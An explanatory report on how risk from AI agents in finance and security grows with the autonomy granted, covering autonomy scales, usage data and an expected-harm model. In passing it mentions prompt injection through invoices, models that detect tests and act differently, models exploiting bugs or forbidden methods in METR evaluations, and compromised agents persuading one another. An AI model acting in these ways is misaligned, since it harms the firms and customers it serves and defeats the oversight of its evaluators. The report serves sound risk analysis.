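# Autonomous AI Agents in Finance and Cybersecurity: How Risk Changes with the Autonomy Granted

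## What it means to grant an agent autonomy, and why risk is said to rise with it

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out. Most agents today are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to programs that let it search a database, run a command or send money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), which two Federal Reserve researchers wrote in their own name, lists payments, customer operations, data handling and software deployment among the functions where companies now use agents.

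The autonomy granted to an agent is what it may do without a person's decision. Many writers on the subject hold that risk rises with autonomy. This can mean that agents are becoming riskier over time, as models improve and spread, or that the same model becomes riskier when its owner lets it do more alone. The two claims are easily confused, but a bank considering whether to raise a payment agent's spending limit needs evidence on the second, not the first.

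### From an instruction to a finished result

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use.

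How agents work is less disputed. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) describes a cycle in which the model receives an instruction or new information and picks an action. If the action runs a tool, for example to read a file or send a payment, it is known as a tool call, and the tool's output goes back to the model as input for the next round. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the harness in its glossary as the software that keeps this cycle running without a person triggering each step.

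Suppose a bank tells an agent to pay this week's supplier invoices. The agent makes one tool call to open the inbox and another to read an invoice. It then looks up the supplier and finds that the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file. Nobody has told it what to do about that. It could write to the supplier, put the invoice aside, or accept the new number and pay.

Suppose a security team tells an agent to deal with the overnight alerts, one of which shows a laptop contacting an unfamiliar server. The agent pulls the login records and looks up the server's address. Then it either leaves a note for the morning shift or disconnects the laptop from the network, which interrupts its owner's work.

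Both agents reach the choice partway through the task, while they are picking their own next steps. A person who sees only the result, such as twelve paid invoices or a closed alert, finds out about the choice late or never.

An agent takes over some of the judgement that older automation left to people. Security teams now script many of their responses as fixed playbooks that run when a given alert arrives, but *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, points out that human analysts kept the harder work of judging which alerts are real and choosing the remedy. Trading programs that follow fixed rules similarly leave the judgement to people.

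### Four things an owner can grant

"More autonomy" can mean at least four things, and an owner can grant each of them without the others.

The most familiar way to vary an agent's autonomy is to change the number of steps it takes between reviews. A bank can require approval, where a person must decide on each payment or batch before it takes effect. It can also rely on monitoring, where someone who can stop the agent watches its actions as they happen or reads the log afterwards.

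An agent's permissions are separate from its autonomy. They are technical limits on the systems, data and funds it can reach and the actions it can take, and they determine its blast radius, which is the accounts, records or money that one wrong action can affect. An agent that can pay only forty known suppliers has a small blast radius even if nobody reviews its payments for a month.

An agent may also have the power to take irreversible actions, whose harm nobody can undo. Drafting a payment is reversible, but releasing a final one is not, even if a manager has approved it. If a security agent isolates a laptop, someone loses an hour of work, but if it wipes the laptop, it may destroy the only copy of some data. Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

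The last part of autonomy is the freedom to choose the method. An agent told to "pay to the account on file, otherwise stop" has little of this freedom. An agent told to "get the suppliers paid" has a lot, and could use an unanticipated strategy, a way of reaching the goal that the people who set the task did not foresee and would not have allowed.

Safin and Balta use "autonomy" for the degree of human involvement alone and call the agent's reach its "agency". Two of their example designs show that an agent can rank high on one and low on the other. One agent scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, almost unsupervised, but cannot alter any official record. Another can update a database or send a formal notice, sometimes irrevocably, but only when a human operator triggers the step. Which agent has more autonomy depends on whether the word refers to human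 involvement or to reach.

Fewer reviews give people fewer chances to correct an agent's errors, so Safin and Balta conclude that an owner who reduces human involvement should also narrow the agent's reach. They present this as design reasoning, and their curves of the trade-off are a sketch that assumes no formal relationship.

### Three scales, and two agents that change places

Several groups have tried to put autonomy on a scale. Three of the scales matter here because each measures something different.

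*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, 2025) sorts systems into five levels by how much control over the running program has passed from the developers' code to the model. At the lowest level, a simple processor, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, a router, the output selects one of two paths that a developer wrote. At the third, the model chooses a function and its inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent, the model also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, the model writes new code and runs it, and only this level counts as fully autonomous.

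*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is blocked or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch. The user may itself be another AI agent, so an action can have an approver without any person having decided on it.

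The third scale is specific to financial transactions. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce conducted by agents, distinguishes four levels by who authorises them. At Level 0 the agent advises and people act. At Level 1 it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At Level 2 it executes a broad range of transactions within a policy, with periodic human review. At Level 3 it manages a portfolio or a financial operation with no oversight of individual transactions, and people set only its goals and constraints.

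One hypothetical agent pays invoices with a fixed set of tools under a fixed policy. Staff read its log on Fridays and can switch it off but cannot redirect it. A second agent writes and runs its own code to model a company's currency exposure, asks the treasurer which scenarios to pursue, and recommends a trade for the treasurer to place.

| | Control of the program (five levels) | Role of the user (five levels) | Authority over transactions (Levels 0 to 3) |
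|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Fourth: multi-step agent | Fifth: observer | Level 2: delegated |
| Currency-modelling agent | Fifth: writes and runs code | Third: consultant | Level 0: advisory |

The currency agent is the more autonomous of the two on the first scale but far less autonomous on the other two. Its top rank on the first scale is arguable, because Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps an agent's actions away from real systems, is such a constraint. Feng and colleagues use one example agent for all five user roles, and it can execute code from the start, so a single agent can also rank differently on their scale and the first.

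Other scales give autonomy further meanings. Su and colleagues rank agents partly by memory and by the ability to revise their own strategies, which makes autonomy hard to tell from intelligence. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines the top level as a system that develops its own objectives. So "fully autonomous" may describe an agent that writes its own code, one that nobody can redirect, one that trades without approvals or one that sets its own goals. Researchers need to choose among these meanings before they can test whether fully autonomous agents are riskier.

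### The argument that risk rises as people cede control

Mitchell and colleagues make the best-known case for the claim. They collected statements from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles about what agents are and what good or harm they do. They used these to list fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and examined how each is affected as an agent moves up their scale.

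They found three patterns. Inherent risks, such as a language model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. Amplified risks arise when greater autonomy magnifies an existing weakness. In the countervailing pattern, greater autonomy brings both new risks and new benefits. They mark risk as amplified for nine of the fourteen values, and as also inherent for five of those nine. They mark the other five values, which include efficiency and assistance to the user, as countervailing.

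An error can do more damage as an agent gains autonomy. A false statement from a simple processor is a wrong sentence, which a reader can check. In a system that picks tools, the same falsehood leads to the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent the error carries into each later step. Greater access also adds risk, since an agent that can use a bank account for shopping could drain it. On security, Mitchell and colleagues see a break between their fourth and fifth levels. Up to the fourth, developers control the code that an agent can use and can, for instance, block its communication with outsiders. At the fifth, an agent writes its own code and can open breaches that the developers never foresaw. People who come to trust a system that is usually right will also check it less. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents and that semi-autonomous ones,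 which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues analysed values and literature; they did not run one agent at two levels of autonomy and count the harm. The ratings are the judgement of four people and are not always consistent. For example, the symbol for humanlikeness marks a risk that grows with autonomy, but the explanation beside it describes benefits and risks at every level. The scale also changes several things at once. An agent that writes its own code has more freedom of method than a multi-step agent and very likely more reach, so even a proven rise in harm between the two levels would not show an owner which of these to restrict. Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar position and add arguments of their own, but they cite Mitchell and colleagues in support, and their paper is not an independent measurement.

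The paper is also out of date in one respect. In early 2025 it reported that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases on their own. Mao and colleagues describe a payment protocol for agents, written by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, that is now in use.

Still, the core of the argument seems right for checks that work, because removing one and changing nothing else lets more errors through. But some checks may not work. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intervention can make a result worse, for example when the material is too complex for the user to follow. They also worry that approvers who have stopped paying attention will approve actions without checking them. If so, changing the user's role from approver to observer removes less protection than the labels suggest.

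### Autonomy as a choice

Feng and colleagues call autonomy "a deliberate design decision" rather than an automatic result of better models. To demonstrate this, they keep the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States the same, and vary only the user's role. As operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. As observer, the user has no say in the research and receives a finished report with data analysis and charts. The agent's capability, which is what it can do when nothing restricts it, is the same in both cases.

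Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the same distinction into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. They compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a job but must still ask first. Reviewers rate what the agent can do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then choose an allowed level at or below that ceiling, based on the possible impact of the agent's actions, whether those actions can be reversed, and who is accountable for mistakes. The company rated one of its own data-engineering agents as highly capable but deliberately held it at a lower level. Conversely, a weaker system can have more freedom within a narrow task.

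In practice, it is hard to separate an agent's capability from the autonomy it has been granted. To find an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose giving it tasks with no help at first, then adding user involvement until it reaches a set success rate. The least involvement it needs determines its level. But this procedure measures how capable the agent is on its own, not how much its owner allows it to do. They also note that an agent that needs one click of approval to start earning money may be about as risky as one that needs none.

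Answering the two questions at the start requires distinguishing an agent's capability from the autonomy it is granted. If incidents increase as models improve, but permissions and reviews stay the same, the likelier cause is greater capability or wider use. To learn what autonomy itself contributes, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change how much autonomy it is given.

### Why finance and cybersecurity are hard cases

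Banks have long managed the risk of faulty models, and Nagaraj and Lee ask how much of that practice carries over to agents. Some of it does, but an agent's output is an action, while a credit model's output is an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Someone usually has time to check an estimate before an error in it causes a loss.

The source of the danger also differs, because attackers, unlike recessions, study the defences they face. They can plant text in an invoice or a web page to make an agent follow their instructions, which is called prompt injection, and when one version fails they write another. Past default rates help a bank predict future ones within a stable period, but past attacks set no upper limit on future attacks. Nagaraj and Lee add that a system that can detect a test may behave differently during it, a complication with no parallel in banking.

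Financial reserves cannot make up for every loss. A bank can hold capital to cover bad loans, but it cannot restore the secrecy of leaked customer records or recover an irrevocable payment to a thief. In their mathematical model, Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of spending on detection and repair can satisfy a limit on irreversible harm, which leaves only prevention. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fails where an approval step actually holds a payment until someone has looked at it, so the result applies to checks that come too late, not to all human review.

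When agents act quickly, human checks are more likely to come late. *BlueSTAR* describes a cyber-espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80 to 90% of the work against roughly thirty targets. Its human operators stepped in at only four to six points. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a breach in which agents under evaluation took thousands of separate actions. Mao and colleagues expect market manipulation by agents that run continuously, adjust to the market's response and coordinate across several exchanges.

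For defenders, though, speed is also a reason to grant agents more autonomy. *AgentSOC* (2026), another proposal for automating security work, cites figures of two to four hours of manual triage by analysts, with nearly 70% of alerts getting no further investigation. Those neglected alerts are also a risk, but a scale of autonomy does not capture it because it comes from inaction. If a person must make every decision, an intrusion may move faster than the analyst can respond, but an agent left to decide alone may shut down the payroll server on a false alarm. The defender's and attacker's agents may also keep adapting to each other with little to stop the escalation, a gap that *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies in current defences. The same survey cites work by Knack and Burke, who found that autonomous defence agents can detect and contain threats quickly but need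 explicit limits on their authority to take irreversible actions.

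## How much autonomy agents have now in finance and security

Exposure to agents grows as more organisations run them and as each agent is allowed to do more before a person checks its work. Measurements from late 2024 to late 2026 show both increases. Most of these measurements come from software development, where agents spread first, and there is much less evidence on banks and security teams.

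### How long agents run, and who approves their actions

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use its Claude models. Anthropic examined sessions from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding agent. It also studied its public API, which outside companies use to build Claude into their own software. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one API request to the next, so it examined 998,481 tool calls individually.

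Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests may be due to a rapid influx of new users and to people returning from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays.

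Anthropic argues that better models cannot fully explain the increase, because the curve rose smoothly and did not jump with each release. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it harder work. The smooth curve is suggestive, but it could also appear if people moved to each new model gradually.

Approval habits also differ with experience. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The figures don't measure how well either approach protects anyone, and they compare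 newer users with experienced ones rather than showing a trend over calendar time. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was a heavy user and may have been readier to trust the agent from the start.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops that Anthropic sampled, and asked for approval before acting in 11%.

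### What the agents were doing, and how Claude rated it

Anthropic had Claude score each action in the API calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a failed action would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means that it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores.

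| Cluster of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Stealing credentials and gaining extra privileges in security tests | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The trading cluster's risk score of 2.2 is surprisingly low for an agent that moves money with little direction. One reason may be that Claude rated each call separately, and a thousand small trades can add up to a large loss even if each looks harmless. Anthropic also could not tell whether real money was involved, because a simulated trade can look the same as a real one. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. It uses the scores to compare actions and puts little weight on any one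 number.

Nor can the clusters settle whether autonomy makes an agent riskier, because trading and record retrieval are different jobs.

Across the sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. In the same sample, 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

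People were less involved in harder work. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who grant more freedom, may also bring the harder tasks. Both percentages are probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes detected involvement where there was none. However, the figures may also miss some human review, because a customer may check an agent's output later in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

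The study covers a single provider, and the model that took the actions also rated them. Anthropic's staff could not check its ratings against the underlying data because of privacy rules. Sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, which helps explain why software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sample. Finance makes up no more than a few percent.

### What has changed since February 2026

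Anthropic has not repeated the study in the same form, but it has released related figures. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and that share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These figures measure different things from the February series, so they do not extend it, but they also show people giving up step-by-step approval.

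The August announcement also changed the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. An automated classifier now checks each action in place of a person, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. Many users therefore grant more autonomy than before without choosing to. Enterprise customers, who are more likely to include large banks, had to opt in at first, though Anthropic planned to change their default as well.

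Agents are gaining more power to act, according to data from outside Anthropic. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something, such as a file or an account balance. Measured by downloads, a proxy for use, the share of tools that change something rose from 27% to 65%. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most tools that change something serve medium-stakes work, but high-stakes use is growing fast in some areas, including financial transactions.

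A download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool. Stein also notes that an agent's tools do not determine its autonomy. His figures therefore measure what agents can access, while Anthropic's measure how closely people review them. Both sets of figures suggest growing exposure, but they cover different groups of users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. This figure measures how much work people hand over to agents, and an AI developer's researchers are hardly typical of other workers.

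### Adoption in banks and security teams

The broadest survey of finance is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It found "active adoption" of agentic AI at 52% of the financial firms that responded between October 2025 and January 2026. That figure includes the 29% of firms that were only piloting agents, as well as the 23% that had moved further. The university's news release, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the same 52% as "already experimenting", which is a more accurate description.

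Financial technology companies and traditional institutions have deployed agents beyond a pilot at almost the same rate, 25% and 23%. The gap widens to 57% and 45% when pilots are included. The Cambridge centre also cites a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. Nvidia sells the hardware that agents run on, but its figure is close to the centre's own.

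The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show a trend. Firms volunteered and rated themselves, and those keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. Of the 352 respondents, 129 had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000, so the results provide little evidence about the largest banks.

The adoption figures also don't show how much autonomy agents have. A bank counts towards the 52% whether its agent drafts memos for staff or releases payments overnight. A large bank's approval rules and payment limits would show what its agents may do unsupervised, but neither Cambridge's figures nor Nvidia's include them. However, 55% of the financial firms surveyed named loss of human oversight as a leading risk.

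The use of agents in security operations is even harder to measure, because the Cambridge centre did not survey security teams and Anthropic did not report how many of them use Claude or what they let it do. Anthropic's clusters show agents doing security work with high autonomy, but much of that work was probably testing. The closest thing to an adoption figure is from the Cambridge survey, in which 42% of financial firms had fully deployed AI for software engineering. The centre warns that AI now produces too much code, too quickly, for manual review to be effective. Agents do not write all of that code, but a flaw that reviewers miss can give an attacker a way into the bank.

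### Why autonomy and capability need separate measures

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluator METR updates with new results, explains how it is measured. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

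The length of tasks that AI agents can finish has grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also showed a weakness in designing AI evaluations. METR asked models for new ones, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

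Time horizons are also much less precise than they sound. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A model's attempts to cheat can also distort the result. METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or used forbidden methods.

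Results on ordinary work are lower. OpenAI estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Those tasks are far shorter than a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and overstate what agents can do in messy ones. Finance may be harder still. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a test of long professional tasks on which the best model scored 12% overall. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that only one model scored above zero in the finance section.

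METR's five-hour figure for Opus 4.5 measures task length by how long a person would take, while Anthropic's figure of about 42 minutes for the 99.9th-percentile turn measures how long the agent works. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that people use only a fraction of what agents can do. If an agent takes 40 minutes to finish a programming job that would take an engineer five hours, METR would class it as a five-hour task and Claude Code would log a 40-minute turn, a difference due entirely to the agent's speed. If the next model did the same job in 20 minutes, the turn would be shorter even though the owner had granted just as much freedom.

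The conditions differ too. METR's agents work without human interaction or real consequences, and its time horizon is defined by a set success rate. A Claude Code turn counts regardless of the quality of the work, and it may end because the agent asked a question.

Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, but concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It has better evidence from its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That supports giving a coding agent more autonomy in a company full of AI specialists, where tests catch many mistakes.

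It does not carry over easily to a payment agent. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that it has too few tasks to measure a horizon at 99%. To find out whether a bank is restricting its agent too much, someone would have to test the agent on the bank's own payments, at the error rate the bank can accept.

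## How to estimate the risk that a grant of autonomy adds

The error rate a bank can accept depends on what an error costs, since the rate counts a misdirected payment of $50 the same as one of $5 million. Much of the writing on agent risk only ranks the risks. Su and colleagues, for example, treat scripted chatbots as low-risk and list new vulnerabilities at each higher level of autonomy, but give no probabilities or losses. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula that banks use for bad loans, so that an owner can calculate and compare the risk of the present grant and a proposed one.

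### The formula

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the money it will not get back, and the amount outstanding at the time. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee replace these with:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The formula covers one episode, such as a customer session or a batch of invoices. In an episode, the agent takes up to *T* consequential steps, which are tool calls where it could take a harmful action.

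The per-step hazard, *h*, is the chance that a single consequential step is harmful. The agent gets through one step safely with probability 1 − *h*, and through all *T* consequential steps with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*, if the hazard stays the same and no step affects the next. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

Severity is the harm that remains after recovery. If a bank notices 90% of its misdirected payments in time and reverses 94% of those, it recovers about 85% of the misdirected payments (a recoverability of 0.85) and loses the other 15%.

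Nagaraj and Lee measure the blast radius by what the agent could reach under attack, which may be much more than it normally uses. They compare this to an unused credit line, which a bank includes in its exposure because the borrower may draw on it before defaulting. An attacker may likewise use permissions that the agent has never needed.

All four things an owner can grant affect this estimate. Longer stretches between reviews raise *T*, and wider permissions raise the blast radius. The power to take irreversible actions cuts recoverability to zero for those actions, which alone multiplies their expected harm by nearly seven if recoverability was 0.85 before. Freedom of method has no term of its own and can only appear as a higher *h*. The estimate is weakest here because owners cannot estimate how often an agent will use a strategy they have not imagined, and agents have used such strategies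 in real incidents.

An owner also has to repeat the calculation for each kind of harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nobody can justify a dollar value for a leaked customer record, so they treat financial, data and compliance harms separately.

### Comparing two grants

Suppose a payment agent has a per-step hazard of 0.004. The probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.996^12, or 4.7%, over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability, because some of the episodes that go wrong in the second half have already gone wrong in the first. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps raises the probability "super-linearly", which would mean more than doubling it, but their own formula gives the smaller increase. The curve flattens over long runs, with a probability of 63% at 250 steps and 87% at 500.

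The flattening should not reassure the owner, because an episode with three bad payments counts only once. The expected number of harmful actions is *h* × *T*, which exactly doubles, from 0.048 to 0.096. In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee give a correction for episodes with more than one harmful action. It adds about 2% to the estimate at 12 steps, but 58% when an agent takes an average of one harmful action per episode.

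Suppose the bank also lets each error affect two accounts instead of one and checks the log less often, so recoverability drops from 0.85 to 0.70. Each harmful payment costs $5,000 per account before recovery.

| | Present grant | Proposed grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 12 | 24 | × 2 |
| Probability of a harmful action | 4.7% | 9.2% | × 1.95 |
| Share of the loss not recovered | 15% | 30% | × 2 |
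| Accounts affected | 1 | 2 | × 2 |
| Expected harm per episode | $35 | $275 | × 7.8 |

The drop in recoverability from 0.85 to 0.70 doubles the share of each bad payment that the bank loses. None of these changes looks drastic, but this one is especially easy to underrate because the two figures sound close.

The last row is a figure per episode, though, and longer episodes may mean fewer of them. If the agent takes 240 consequential steps a day and staff review its work afterwards, the bank should expect 0.96 harmful actions a day whether it divides the day into 20 episodes of 12 steps or 10 episodes of 24. Reviewing half as often creates no extra errors here, but it gives each error more time to do damage. The other two factors already capture that effect, so the proposed grant raises the daily harm about fourfold rather than eightfold. A higher number of steps per episode also adds harm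 when the agent takes on new work, or when the bank drops a review that would have stopped a harmful action.

### When one attack worsens everything

The estimate so far assumes normal operation. A successful attack changes every factor at once: the agent takes more harmful actions, staff detect fewer of them because the attacker hides the traces, and the agent uses permissions it normally leaves unused. Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for a similar pattern, in which a borrower's debt grows just as the borrower becomes less able to pay.

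In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, 3% of episodes are under attack. In those episodes, the hazard for financial harm rises from 0.004 to 0.18 per step, recoverability falls from 0.85 to 0.25, and the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.5. The payment agent's expected harm is $35 in an ordinary episode and about $8,500 in an attacked one. The average, weighted by how often each type occurs, is $289 per episode.

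An analyst who averages each factor over all episodes and then multiplies the averages gets only $64. The average hazard, unrecovered share and reach are each a little higher than on an ordinary day, but the averages don't show that the bad values occur together in the same few episodes.

The full simulation also includes random loss sizes and a class of irreversible transfers. The expected loss across 500,000 episodes of 12 steps each was $1,775, compared with $838 when Nagaraj and Lee treated the factors as independent. One episode in a thousand lost at least $373,084. Attacks were under way in 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

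Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters for illustration and warn against reading them as estimates, so none of these figures describes a real bank. An attack that multiplies the hazard by 45 was also bound to dominate the worst episodes. But the arithmetic still applies to real cases. If attacks worsen several factors together, an owner should estimate the harm separately for ordinary and attacked episodes and then combine the estimates.

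The share of episodes under attack is the hardest input to estimate, because attackers decide when to strike. The simulation fixes it at 3% for episodes of a single length. But an agent that runs for longer usually reads more e-mails, invoices and web pages, any of which may contain a prompt injection. A longer grant could therefore also raise the attack rate, and the formula has no term for that.

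Moderate attacks can also exceed the limits on harm. Nagaraj and Lee tested a set of controls that had kept harm within every limit, making the attack worse in one respect at a time. No single change broke all the limits, but a moderate increase in every respect at once did, with harm reaching 1.5 to 2.3 times what the limits allowed.

### Many agents on one model

A bank that finds one agent useful will probably run hundreds. If their errors are independent, most agents won't have unusually large losses on the same day, so the bank can hold a smaller buffer for each. In the simulation, the buffer needed to cover recoverable financial losses at a 99% standard is $2,245 for a single agent, but only $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents.

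If the 256 agents share one underlying model, each needs $782, or about $200,000 for the whole fleet instead of $39,000. The average loss is the same in both fleets, but a jailbreak or faulty update that affects one agent on a shared model can affect them all, so losses on the worst days are much larger.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that part of this risk does not shrink as the fleet grows. In their example, a shared fault occurs 3% of the time and causes each agent one unit of harm, while ordinary errors add an average of 0.15 units per agent. In a very large fleet, the shared fault is present in three-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the average loss per agent in those outcomes is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units, against 0.18 overall. Adding agents reduces the variation from ordinary errors but not the 0.6 units from the shared fault.

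However, they overstate the result elsewhere in writing that such a fleet earns "zero diversification credit". A buffer of $782 is about a third of the $2,245 that one agent needs alone, so pooling still removed most of the required buffer. The credit would be zero only if all the agents always failed together, but the simulated attacks on them, though correlated, do not always coincide.

Running different models may not be a sufficient remedy if the agents read one another's output. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with no model, prompt or tool in common can still fail together if they defer to each other more in a crisis than on a calm day. They call this assumption about deference a conjecture, and nobody has yet tested agents under stress. The nearest evidence comes from Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a herding test originally run on finance professionals. The models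 followed their own private information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. Models instructed to maximise profit did start to follow the crowd when it was profitable, though they passed up most of these opportunities.

Agents can also compromise one another. An outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If shared passwords and tools spread the compromise from each agent to an average of 0.8 others, the fleet is below that threshold. Suppose the agents can also message each other, and each compromised agent persuades an average of 0.4 others to take the harmful action. If the persuaded agents then spread the compromise by both routes, the average rises to 1.2, and a single outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. An owner estimating the blast radius of one agent should therefore include the agents it can message as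 well as the accounts it can open.

### Whether review can stop an irreversible action

Buffers do not help with irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention can limit it. Their proof, Theorem 1.6, assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and the numbers depend heavily on that assumption.

A bank could cap the 99th percentile of losses, which only one episode in a hundred exceeds, or the average loss across that worst 1%, called the expected shortfall. Without any controls, the simulated percentile is about $17,000 and the expected shortfall about $166,000. When Nagaraj and Lee added review and repair, the percentile dropped below their limit of $2,500, but the expected shortfall never did. A bank that checks only the percentile could therefore approve an agent that occasionally causes very large losses.

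The theorem uses expected shortfall in a simpler model than the simulation. An irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000 and happens in 0.59% of episodes under the worst attack considered. Those episodes can make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in that 1% is at least 59% of $50,000, or nearly $30,000. Many of the transfers exceed the minimum, which raises the average to $147,979. Both figures are far above $2,500, and under the theorem's assumption no amount of review or repair changes them.

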